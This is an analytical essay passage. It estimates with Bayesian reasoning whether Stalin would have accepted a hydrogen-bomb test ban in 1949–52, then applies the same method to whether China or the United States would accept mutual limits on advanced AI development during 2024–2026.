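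A government can also copy the condition in which participants learned every partner's decision. It cannot see what a rival would have done, but it can make some small offers that its own experts expect to fail. If the experts give each of twelve minor offers a 30 per cent chance, they should expect three or four acceptances. Eight acceptances, all honoured, would suggest that the experts were too pessimistic, since their estimate implies only about a one in a hundred chance of that many. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one leader may decide all twelve answers in the same mood. The test is still useful, because a government that makes only the offers it expects to succeed will never discover that its expectations are too low.

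When a government decides against making a larger offer, officials could write down how they expected the rival to respond and why. In 1968, for example, an American official might have put the chance of Soviet agreement to a ban on multiple warheads at 15 per cent, reasoning that the new missiles were already under way. Kataev's papers date the start of design work to 1969 and 1970, so a historian could now tell that this reason was wrong, but not whether 15 per cent was too low.

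## A complete judgement: the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever asked the other whether it would do without the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which American officials called the Super, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Only the difficulty of delivering it limits its power, and scientists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

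The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. President Harry Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, and American scientists set off the first one, a device called Mike, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an equivalent three years later. Nobody had offered Moscow an agreement on restraint, so any judgement about whether it would have accepted one has to rest on indirect evidence.

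### Four offers that nobody made

The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the committee's report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All of them hoped the world could avoid developing it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

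Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb, without asking Stalin for anything in return. They hoped that the American example would help to limit war. They accepted that Moscow might build the weapon anyway, but argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would then be enough to retaliate with.

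The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite all nations to join in "a solemn pledge" not to develop the weapon. Their text does not make clear whether the United States would have held back if Moscow had declined. The committee's joint report suggests not, since it explains that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, also concluded that Fermi reluctantly thought the United States would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. (Fermi had supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again from 1947.)

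McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, worked out a more precise version in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Under what he called a thermonuclear test ban, neither government would set off a fusion explosion large enough to reach the international atmosphere. Theoretical work could continue, and no inspector would have to enter the Soviet Union, because the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test would also detect a fusion test.

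Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, made the last attempt at restraint. In early 1952 he told Acheson that the first real test would end any chance of stopping these weapons. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody took the idea to Truman.

| Offer | What it required | Who was bound | How cheating would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral renunciation, October 1949 | Never building the Super | The United States | Nothing to cheat on |
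| Fermi and Rabi's pledge, October 1949 | Not developing or building the Super | Every country that joined | Traces of a test |
| Bundy's test ban, as it might have been in 1949 | No large fusion explosions | The United States and the Soviet Union | Traces of a test |
| Bush's delay, early 1952 | Postponing the November test to seek agreement | The United States at first | Traces of a test |

On the Soviet side, Stalin would have decided on all of them.

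The offers also differ in what they would have banned. All eight advisers supported the booster, a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion, and the United States had already planned to test one in 1951. A strict reading of Bundy's ban could have stopped that test, though Fermi and Rabi did not intend to prevent it. The Soviets would have had a similar problem, because the bomb they tested in August 1953 got about a fifth of its energy from fusion, and Americans have argued ever since about whether it was a hydrogen bomb. Stalin might have accepted a ban on bombs of unlimited power and still tested this one.

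Bundy had been close to these events. His *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952) enclosed the minutes of a government panel on disarmament for Dulles, who was a member. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer and Bush among the other members, and Bundy writes that Oppenheimer later became his friend. He therefore had some reason to think well of the missed chance, but he expressly did not claim that Stalin would have promptly accepted.

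It is also doubtful that Truman could have made such an offer. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan of the State Department that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal for international control would stir up too much dissent to be approved in time. The three officials Truman asked for advice had no staff study of a ban and met him for seven minutes on 31 January. By Bundy's account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", heard that they could, and said there was no choice. The pledge still counts as an option that people considered, because Fermi and Rabi put it in an official report.

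### What Moscow was already doing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing the hydrogen bomb. They could not know what the Soviets were doing, but *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) and two companion articles draw on papers from the Russian presidential archive, the atomic ministry and the weapons laboratory. Goncharov worked at that laboratory and helped to develop the 1955 bomb. That gave him excellent access, and probably a wish to show that the programme was original and that the Americans had forced its pace.

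| Date | Soviet programme | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | A small theory group starts work | Theoretical work under way since 1942 |
| June 1948 | The government orders feasibility studies and a second group | Low priority |
| 31 January 1950 | No order yet to build | Truman announces his decision |
| 26 February 1950 | The government orders two types of hydrogen bomb | An order for an all-out effort follows in March |
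| Spring 1951 | | Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam find a workable design |
| 1 November 1952 | | Mike, 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Layered bomb, 0.4 megatons | |
| 1 March 1954 | In March and April, scientists find a design like Teller and Ulam's | Bravo, 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Two-stage bomb, 1.6 megatons | |

(A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb came before Truman's decision. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Yakov Zeldovich's group began studying fusion in June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed account of the American ideas, and Stalin had a translation by 20 April. On 10 June the government told the weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and gave a Moscow physics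 institute 48 hours to set up a second group. That autumn a member of the second group, Andrei Sakharov, thought of a new design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

The historian Gennady Gorelik calls this order a "crash program" and uses it to defend Teller, who had pressed for the American bomb. Goncharov reads it more cautiously in *The Race Accelerates*, pointing out that its stated purpose was the "testing of existing data", not building a weapon. By June 1949 the scientists had drawn up recommendations for the next stage, but Beria, who ran the project, made no new administrative decision until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days the committee in charge was discussing how to speed up the work. On 26 February the government ordered a layered bomb of one megaton, weighing up to five tons, and a second type based on the older American idea.

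The timing suggests that Truman's announcement set off the Soviet decision to build. Avraami Zavenyagin, a Soviet official, said much the same in private. He told the party's Central Committee in July 1953 that the Americans had begun work on the hydrogen bomb on Truman's order and that "we took it up as well", according to Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok in the Cold War International History Project bulletin. But he was boasting about catching up, so he had reason to make the Americans sound as if they had started first.

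Historians once had less evidence. David Holloway's *Research note* of 1979–80 reported that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus. Bundy wrote in 1982 that there was no evidence of hesitation in Moscow. Goncharov's papers now provide some evidence of hesitation, which slightly helps Bundy's case.

But a pause doesn't show willingness to sign a ban. The project's leaders had to finish the first atomic bomb, which took until late August 1949, and they also had to choose between two competing designs. Work continued at lower levels, and on 2 December 1949 the head of the weapons laboratory ordered the recruitment of more theorists. Beria may have been waiting to see what the Americans would do, or he may have been preoccupied with other matters.

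Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb before 1950 is weak evidence about whether Moscow would have accepted a ban. A government that preferred a ban would still have wanted to know whether the bomb was possible, and the United States had been studying it for seven years when Fermi and Rabi proposed their pledge. If a willing Soviet government would have done this much early work 60 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 90 per cent, the likelihood ratio is two thirds, and the early work lowers the odds that Moscow was willing by a third.

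Beria's reaction to the Mike test is even less informative. He knew from "certain data" that the Americans had carried out a test, and on 2 December 1952 he wrote to his officials that building the layered bomb was "of paramount importance" and that they had to "marshal every effort" to finish it. Any government would have hurried after such a test, whether or not it would have signed a ban a few months earlier. The memo does support the physicist Hans Bethe's warning in May 1952 that publicly intensifying the American effort would push the Russians further into developing the weapon.

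By 1952 the Soviet programme was much harder to stop. The government had ordered tritium and lithium fuel for the bombs in 1950, and in December 1951 it set March 1953 as the date for a first test. Bush would have been asking Stalin to give up a weapon due to be tested in about a year. A halt would still have had one attraction for Moscow, because the Americans were closer to a test, though Soviet leaders probably did not know how much closer.

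### What Sakharov said

The best-known Soviet testimony on the question is Sakharov's. He worked on the bomb from 1948, later became a dissident, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) includes a 1989 passage in which he argued that Stalin and Beria already knew what the weapon could do and would never have given up trying to build it. They would have taken any American step to stop development, temporary or permanent, as a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. Either way, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the enemy's mistake.

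Sakharov was in some ways a good witness. He knew the people who ran the programme and, as a senior designer, how they thought about American moves. His judgement also vindicated Teller, even though he had publicly opposed Teller's missile-defence plans in the 1980s. Archives have since confirmed part of what he said, showing that Stalin received the spy material on the hydrogen bomb in April 1948.

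Sakharov was not present when Stalin or Beria decided anything about American offers. In June 1948 he was a 27-year-old physicist whom the state had just drafted into the project. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, the weapons laboratory's scientific head, asked for permission to show intelligence data on fusion to Sakharov's group leader, Igor Tamm. Beria's officials refused because they did not want "extra" people to see the documents. Gorelik notes that Sakharov never learned about some of the most important papers, including those showing how much Moscow owed to Fuchs. Sakharov's account of how Stalin would have reacted is therefore an informed guess, made 40 years later, about men whose decisions he saw only from below.

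He may also have had a personal reason to believe it. Looking back on his work for Stalin, he wrote that he had been creating "an illusory world to justify myself". If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans did, an American who renounced it would have gained nothing, and the Soviet physicists would have been joining a race that nobody could have prevented. That belief may be true, but it would also have comforted one of the bomb's designers.

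The larger problem is that Sakharov described American steps to stop, which a leader who wanted an advantage might well exploit. He did not discuss a mutual ban that each side could check by looking for fallout. To accept such a ban, Stalin would have had to think that stopping an American test was worth giving up his own, but he would not have had to believe that the Americans were kind. His suspicion of a trick would still have mattered, because he might have feared a secret American test or a hidden purpose in the proposal. But his alternative would have been a race against a richer country that had started earlier.

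For these reasons Sakharov's testimony is stronger evidence that Moscow would not have followed an American renunciation than that it would have refused a mutual test ban. Suppose someone in his position would have made this judgement 30 per cent of the time if Moscow would have followed a renunciation and 90 per cent of the time if it would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third. For a mutual ban, 60 and 90 per cent seem more reasonable, because a witness who expected Stalin to exploit one-sided restraint could easily say so even if Stalin would have signed a treaty. Those figures give a ratio of two thirds.

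### If Stalin had cheated

Even someone who thinks Stalin would have gone ahead has to ask how much that would have harmed the United States. York answered with two alternative histories. In both, the United States follows the advice of Oppenheimer's committee in January 1950, gives up the Super, and continues work on better fission bombs and the booster. The Soviets ignore the example and test their layered bomb in August 1953, as they really did. Washington detects the test and starts its own crash programme.

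| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York reached the American dates by counting from August 1953 and assuming that the work would take about as long as it had after Truman's decision, or a little less. He expected it to go faster because computers had improved, the booster tests would have provided real data on fusion, and a Soviet test would have given the programme broader support. In the worst case, the United States would have been at most about five months behind. It takes several years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, so York thought a gap of a few months would have made no difference.

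He also pointed out that the United States would not have been defenceless. In November 1952 it tested King, a half-megaton pure fission bomb that was probably more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. Without the Super, it would probably have tested King sooner, because the test schedule had depended on Mike.

Later evidence makes York's most probable history less certain. He assumed that, if the Mike test had not shown the Soviets that a better design existed, they would have been slow to find the two-stage design, in which a fission bomb's radiation compresses a separate fusion charge. York also thought that fallout from Mike might have given Soviet scientists useful clues. Hirsch and Mathews went further in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990, arguing that the fallout may well have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. They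 found that British scientists had worked out the same secret after the Americans gave them debris from the 1955 Soviet test.

Goncharov's account supports York's view that American testing spurred the Soviet work. News of the Bravo test in March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had an effective design, and the Soviets found the principle within weeks. But some of them had been looking for a way to build a two-stage bomb since 1952, before the Mike test. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, also argue that the layered bomb, which American experts had long dismissed as a dead end, was a useful weapon and helped its designers reach the two-stage one. The Soviets might therefore have built a two-stage bomb only a little later than they did, even if the Americans had stopped.

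The newer documents also make York's worst case slightly worse. According to Wellerstein and Geist, by August 1955 the Soviets had a larger layered bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. They put off the test while they tried the two-stage bomb, and then cancelled it. Without a two-stage design, they would probably have tested the layered bomb, and the United States could have been up to eight months behind. The layered bomb would not have given Moscow a large arsenal quickly, because it used about four times as much nuclear explosive material as the two-stage bomb. York's general conclusion still holds, because the United States had its fission stockpile throughout.

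York's argument may be weakest on production. The Soviet government ordered the manufacture of lithium-6, the best fusion fuel, in 1950, but the United States did not start building its own plant until May 1952. If the United States had given up the Super, it would have had less reason to build a plant until after August 1953. York thought American production capacity would have made up for any delay, which is plausible, but he offered no figures for lithium.

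Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had claimed that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense" and accepted York's case on technical grounds. But he wrote that no president could have avoided very heavy political damage if a one-sided decision to stay out had been followed by an apparent Soviet breakthrough. He concluded that Truman had chosen rightly between the two options put to him, giving up the Super alone or building it.

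That is a strong objection to unilateral renunciation, though a government should separate harm to a president from harm to the country. The two would have overlapped, since a frightened Congress might have demanded a much larger build-up than the one York imagined and been less willing to support negotiations afterwards. The objection is weaker against a test ban, because the president could have blamed the Soviets if they broke a treaty, or shown that he had proposed one if they refused to sign.

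York also saw a possible gain from restraint that did not depend on Stalin. With luck, the ideas behind very large bombs would have come several years later, when Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. York thought the chance of this outcome was much less than even, but still worth a small risk.

Soviet politics after Stalin's death in March 1953 gives York's hope only modest support. In March 1954 Igor Kurchatov and three other leading physicists drafted an article warning that about 100 hydrogen bombs could make life on Earth impossible, and calling for a complete ban on military uses of atomic energy. Smirnov and Zubok report that Stalin's successors, presumably Khrushchev or Vyacheslav Molotov, blocked its publication. Georgy Malenkov, the head of government, had said publicly that a war could end world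 civilisation, and his colleagues made him retract it. In July 1955 the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told Eisenhower at Geneva that he personally favoured getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons. A delay of a year or two would have brought the decision to a more receptive group of leaders, but by then the Soviets would have had the layered bomb and would probably have strongly wanted to keep it.

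### Weighing the evidence together

The two pieces of evidence can now go into Bayes' rule. The lower prior, 10 per cent, suits someone who shares Jervis's view of Stalin, and the higher one, 50 per cent, suits someone who starts with no view.

| | Moscow would have followed a unilateral renunciation | Moscow would have accepted and kept a mutual test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sakharov's testimony | 1/3 | 2/3 |
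| Soviet work before Truman's decision | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Combined ratio | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Starting from 10% | about 2% | about 5% |
| Starting from 50% | about 18% | about 31% |

Disagreement about what the Soviets were doing in 1948 affects the estimate less than the choice of prior does. If Gorelik is right that the Soviet work was already a crash programme, a ratio of one half might be fairer than two thirds. If Goncharov is right that it was only a feasibility study, the ratio might be 0.9. With a prior of 50 per cent, the estimate for a mutual ban would be 25 per cent on Gorelik's reading and about 38 per cent on Goncharov's. Changing the prior from 50 to 10 per cent moves the estimate much further.

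Multiplying the ratios probably counts some evidence twice, because Sakharov's view of Stalin's plans must have rested partly on having joined the programme early. Leaving out the early work would give about 7 and 40 per cent for a mutual ban.

The prior should also reflect two facts that point in opposite directions. In 1963 Moscow signed a treaty quite close to what Bundy had in mind, but by then Stalin was dead and each side already had the weapon. In the late 1940s Moscow had steadily rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. That plan involved an intrusive international authority, so the rejection is weaker evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a ban that needed none.

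The estimated chance that Stalin would have accepted should be lower for Bush's proposal than for Bundy's, because by 1952 the Soviet government had approved a bomb, a test date and fuel production. If those commitments halve the odds again, the chance is about 2 or 18 per cent.

Whether an offer was worth making also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose York is right that being cheated would have done little harm, and set that harm, *C*, at 10 and the harm from a needless race, *N*, at 50. The threshold for holding back is then 17 per cent. An American who thought a mutual ban had a 31 per cent chance should have been willing to hold back under it, but one who thought it had a 5 per cent chance should not. If the political damage Bundy describes raises *C* to 30, the threshold rises to 38 per cent and neither American should have been willing.

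Proposing a test ban would have been less risky for the United States than holding back unilaterally. In early 1950 it had no workable design for the Super, and Teller and Ulam found one only in the spring of 1951. Washington could have proposed a ban to Moscow during 1950 while continuing theoretical work and preparations for the 1951 experiments, and would have lost little if Stalin had refused. On technical grounds, the offer was worth making even if the chance of his accepting was only 5 per cent.

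There are two good objections. The first is that Stalin could have drawn out the talks while his own scientists worked, and a president in the middle of negotiations would have found it hard to order the first test. Adenauer feared something similar over Germany in 1952. An early deadline would have reduced that risk but made the offer look more like an ultimatum. The second is that Truman had little political freedom at home. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was hinting at a nasty reaction in Congress if there was no crash programme.

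### What is settled, and what would change it

Soviet theorists had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1946, in two groups from 1948, and their political leaders knew about it. This rules out the popular account that the Americans started a race the Soviets would otherwise have ignored. The Soviet order to build the bomb came 26 days after Truman announced his decision, and the committee responsible had met within four days of the announcement. This rules out another popular account, that Truman's decision made no difference because Moscow had already decided to build.

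We can also be fairly confident that Stalin would not have stopped just because the United States had. That was the only question Truman was asked to decide, and even if we start with a generous estimate of the chance that Stalin would have stopped, the evidence lowers it to less than one in five. York's work makes it almost as clear that the United States would have survived if it had stopped and Stalin had not.

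The chance that Stalin would have accepted a mutual test ban is much less certain. It was probably below 50 per cent, but the range of 5 to 31 per cent mostly reflects what people believed about Stalin before they looked at any evidence on the bomb. The fair verdict is "probably unwilling", with low confidence, so there is a real possibility that the race was needless.

The record has a gap from June 1949, when the scientists sent in their recommendations, to 31 January 1950. The most useful paper to find would be a note from Beria explaining why he was holding back. If he wrote that there was no point in building the bomb unless the Americans did, such a statement might be twice as likely from a government willing to accept a ban as from an unwilling one. It would raise the two estimates for a test ban from 5 and 31 per cent to about 9 and 47. A paper setting out terms on which Moscow would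 accept such a ban, if 20 times as likely from a willing government, would raise them to about 50 and 90. The minutes of the committee's meeting in early February 1950 might also help, if they record anyone asking what the Americans would do if Moscow held back.

A Soviet paper with the opposite message, such as an instruction from Stalin to build the bomb whatever the Americans decided, would lower both estimates to about 2 per cent or less.

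Historians should not read much into the lack of any report of such a paper. Russia began declassifying large parts of its nuclear history in 1995 and has published a document series that includes two volumes on the hydrogen bomb, but officials chose what to include. Soviet officials also had little reason in 1949 to write down how they would respond to a test ban proposal, because no American had made them one.

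## Applying the procedure to the race in artificial intelligence

Nobody asked Stalin in 1949 whether he would forgo the hydrogen bomb, so historians still have to guess what he would have said. Similarly, as far as outsiders can tell, neither the United States nor China has proposed to the other that both limit their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, within a decade or so. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable, might follow soon after. Some people fear that humans would lose control of it, and others that the first country to build it could dominate the rest.

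If the race goes on, historians will ask whether China would have accepted restraint, and Chinese historians will ask the same about the United States. Both groups will start with what the two governments said to each other between 2024 and 2026.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in similar words. But neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. A government determined to reach superintelligence first could have agreed to it as easily as one that wanted to stop.

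In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Leading researchers signed both. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the leading American AI company Anthropic, published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, also called that month for a slowdown coordinated between the two countries. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)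 PRESIDENT", and Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI.

Guo was commenting on an argument among Americans, and Washington had made no offer for Beijing to refuse, but people will probably quote his remark as China's refusal. Suppose a Chinese government willing to accept a mutual limit with checks would let its spokesman talk this way 60 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one would do so 85 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7, which lowers a 30 per cent prior that Beijing was willing to 23 per cent.

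Washington did make a specific proposal on 20 September, though on a smaller matter. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans had kept controls on chip exports out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet answered. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. (Trump prefers "super intelligence".)

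That exchange is the clearest case in the record of one government making the other a concrete proposal and getting an answer. It is weak evidence because neither side gave anything up. If a China willing to accept restraint would have agreed 90 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 75 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Together with Guo's remark, the exchange leaves the estimate at about 27 per cent, close to where it began.

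The channel could still produce better evidence later. A government that volunteered news of an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories would be taking a risk that an insincere government might avoid. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents count or what each side would have to tell the other. Until the two governments settle this, nobody can tell whether silence means that nothing went wrong or that one of them broke the agreement. The channel therefore does not yet work as one of the small agreements that Larson recommends for testing a rival's good faith.

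Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese state news agency's report, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi urges both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report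 does not mention military operations. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

An official report of an hour's conversation leaves a lot out, so the omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. But conflicting accounts can do damage, as they did in the test-ban talks when the two sides disagreed about what Dean had told Kuznetsov about inspections. If a Chinese commander let an AI system launch an attack in 2028, the United States would accuse China of breaking a promise that China could say it had never published.

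| Date | Proposal | Who made it | Could the other side check? | What the response shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | Both governments | No | Almost nothing, because a racing government could agree |
| 12 September 2026 | A "speed limit" on AI development | Company heads | No government has proposed terms | Little about China, more about Trump |
| 20 September 2026 | Alerts about AI incidents | The United States | Only after defining an incident | China will accept an arrangement that costs it little |
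| 19 November 2026 | Humans decide on major military operations | Both governments, by Bessent's account | No | Little until both publish the same words |

### Two readings of China

Several researchers think China is not racing for superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country was in such a race when they wrote, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to download. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in October 2026 that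 China did not appear bent on a race for superintelligence.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation. A company that is behind may publish its models to win users from the leader. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence. A country in a hurry to build superintelligence would presumably want them. But Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, which a country preparing for a long race would also do.

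On the other reading, China is a revisionist power that wants to change the international order in its favour, and it would use an American pause to get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this case. The Institute cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power, and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

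Wu's plan is good evidence that Alibaba wants superintelligence, but weaker evidence of what Beijing wants. Altman and Amodei run companies that are building advanced AI as fast as they can, while calling for everyone to slow down together. Wu and Xi could hold the same two views. Chen's description is more relevant because it concerns Xi, who would make the decision, though Chen is an outside observer.

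Some Americans also cite China's character as a reason to doubt that it would accept restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's claim that China sees AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control". Even if true, this claim concerns how Beijing would use AI at home. The Soviet Union was a police state both when it signed the partial test ban, which other countries could verify from outside, and when it broke the biological weapons convention, which they could not. The sceptics' best argument is therefore that an AI agreement would be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, concede that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

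The optimists' case also has a gap, because a country that is not racing may still refuse a formal limit, particularly one that would hold it in second place. In September 2026, many in China saw calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to keep the lead, and Amodei had repeated in his letter that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the letter "self-serving editorializing" timed to protect a vanishing lead. Like a freeze on missile numbers in 1961, a pause on those terms would favour the side that was ahead, and China's refusal would be weak evidence of whether it would accept a fairer one.

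### Whether racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country that races may cause the race it fears, because racing gives its rival a reason to worry about domination and makes it doubt that mutual restraint is possible. They illustrate this with scores for each outcome, and warn readers to trust the order of the scores more than their size.

| Outcome for one country | Usual view | Their revised view |
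|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The usual view is that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Critics of this view lower the score for a mutual race because it makes disasters more likely, including loss of control and preventive war. They also lower the score for racing alone because a small lead might not bring domination, and because spies could steal a leading model.

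On the revised scores, racing is still never worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed. Both score 3 when the rival holds back, and when the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. If the rival is certain to race against a racing opponent, holding back is better once the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in three. If the rival would hold back one time in five even against a racing opponent, the required chance rises to 47 per cent.

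If the United States races openly from 2027 and China follows, China's conduct after 2027 will not show what it would have done if the United States had not raced. Historians would therefore learn most from Chinese budgets and plans that predate any American crash programme, just as the most useful papers on the hydrogen bomb predate the American decision.

### When the weaker side would exploit a pause

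Roussel and colleagues go further and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interest, even if neither trusts the other. In their model, each of two countries either pauses or races. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its system, a figure they base on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. If the winner loses control, each country suffers a loss of *C* on the same scale, so *C* = 3 means the disaster is three times as bad as victory is good.

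The table below gives values of *C* from their formulas, for a race in which the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
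| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

At *C* = 3, two evenly matched countries can agree to pause if they trust each other, and so can a leader and a laggard when the leader's chance of winning is 73 per cent. When it is 88 per cent, the leader is safe enough to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The laggard's fear of disaster is the same in all three rows, but the result changes because a laggard that is further behind has less to lose by gambling.

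So both readings of China could be right at different times, because the same government might keep a pause if it were close behind the United States but exploit one if it were far behind. The size of the gap is disputed. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", while Babic says the gap between Chinese and leading American models is shrinking. Both may be right, since Bessent is talking about chips and Babic about models.

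The model uses a single value of *C* for both countries, and its creators list differing beliefs as a possible extension. They argue that fear of losing control is rising, but most of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters and new safety institutes in allied countries. China did sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, along with 27 other countries and the European Union, but this is the weakest kind of public statement. A private assessment, written for Xi, of the likelihood and severity of a loss of control would be much stronger evidence.

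### Washington as seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst has more direct evidence about Washington, because Trump, who would make the decision, often speaks in public. After Amodei's letter, he told an audience by telephone that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. On 16 November his administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later, in Shenzhen, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

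Suppose a president who would accept a mutual limit would talk like this 30 per cent of the time, and one who would not accept it would do so 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.375, which lowers a 30 per cent prior that he would accept to about 14 per cent. The analyst should count the statements as roughly one piece of evidence, since they repeat one position. The analyst should also weigh the "minimum guardrails" that Trump endorsed on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which suggest some room for a narrow agreement.

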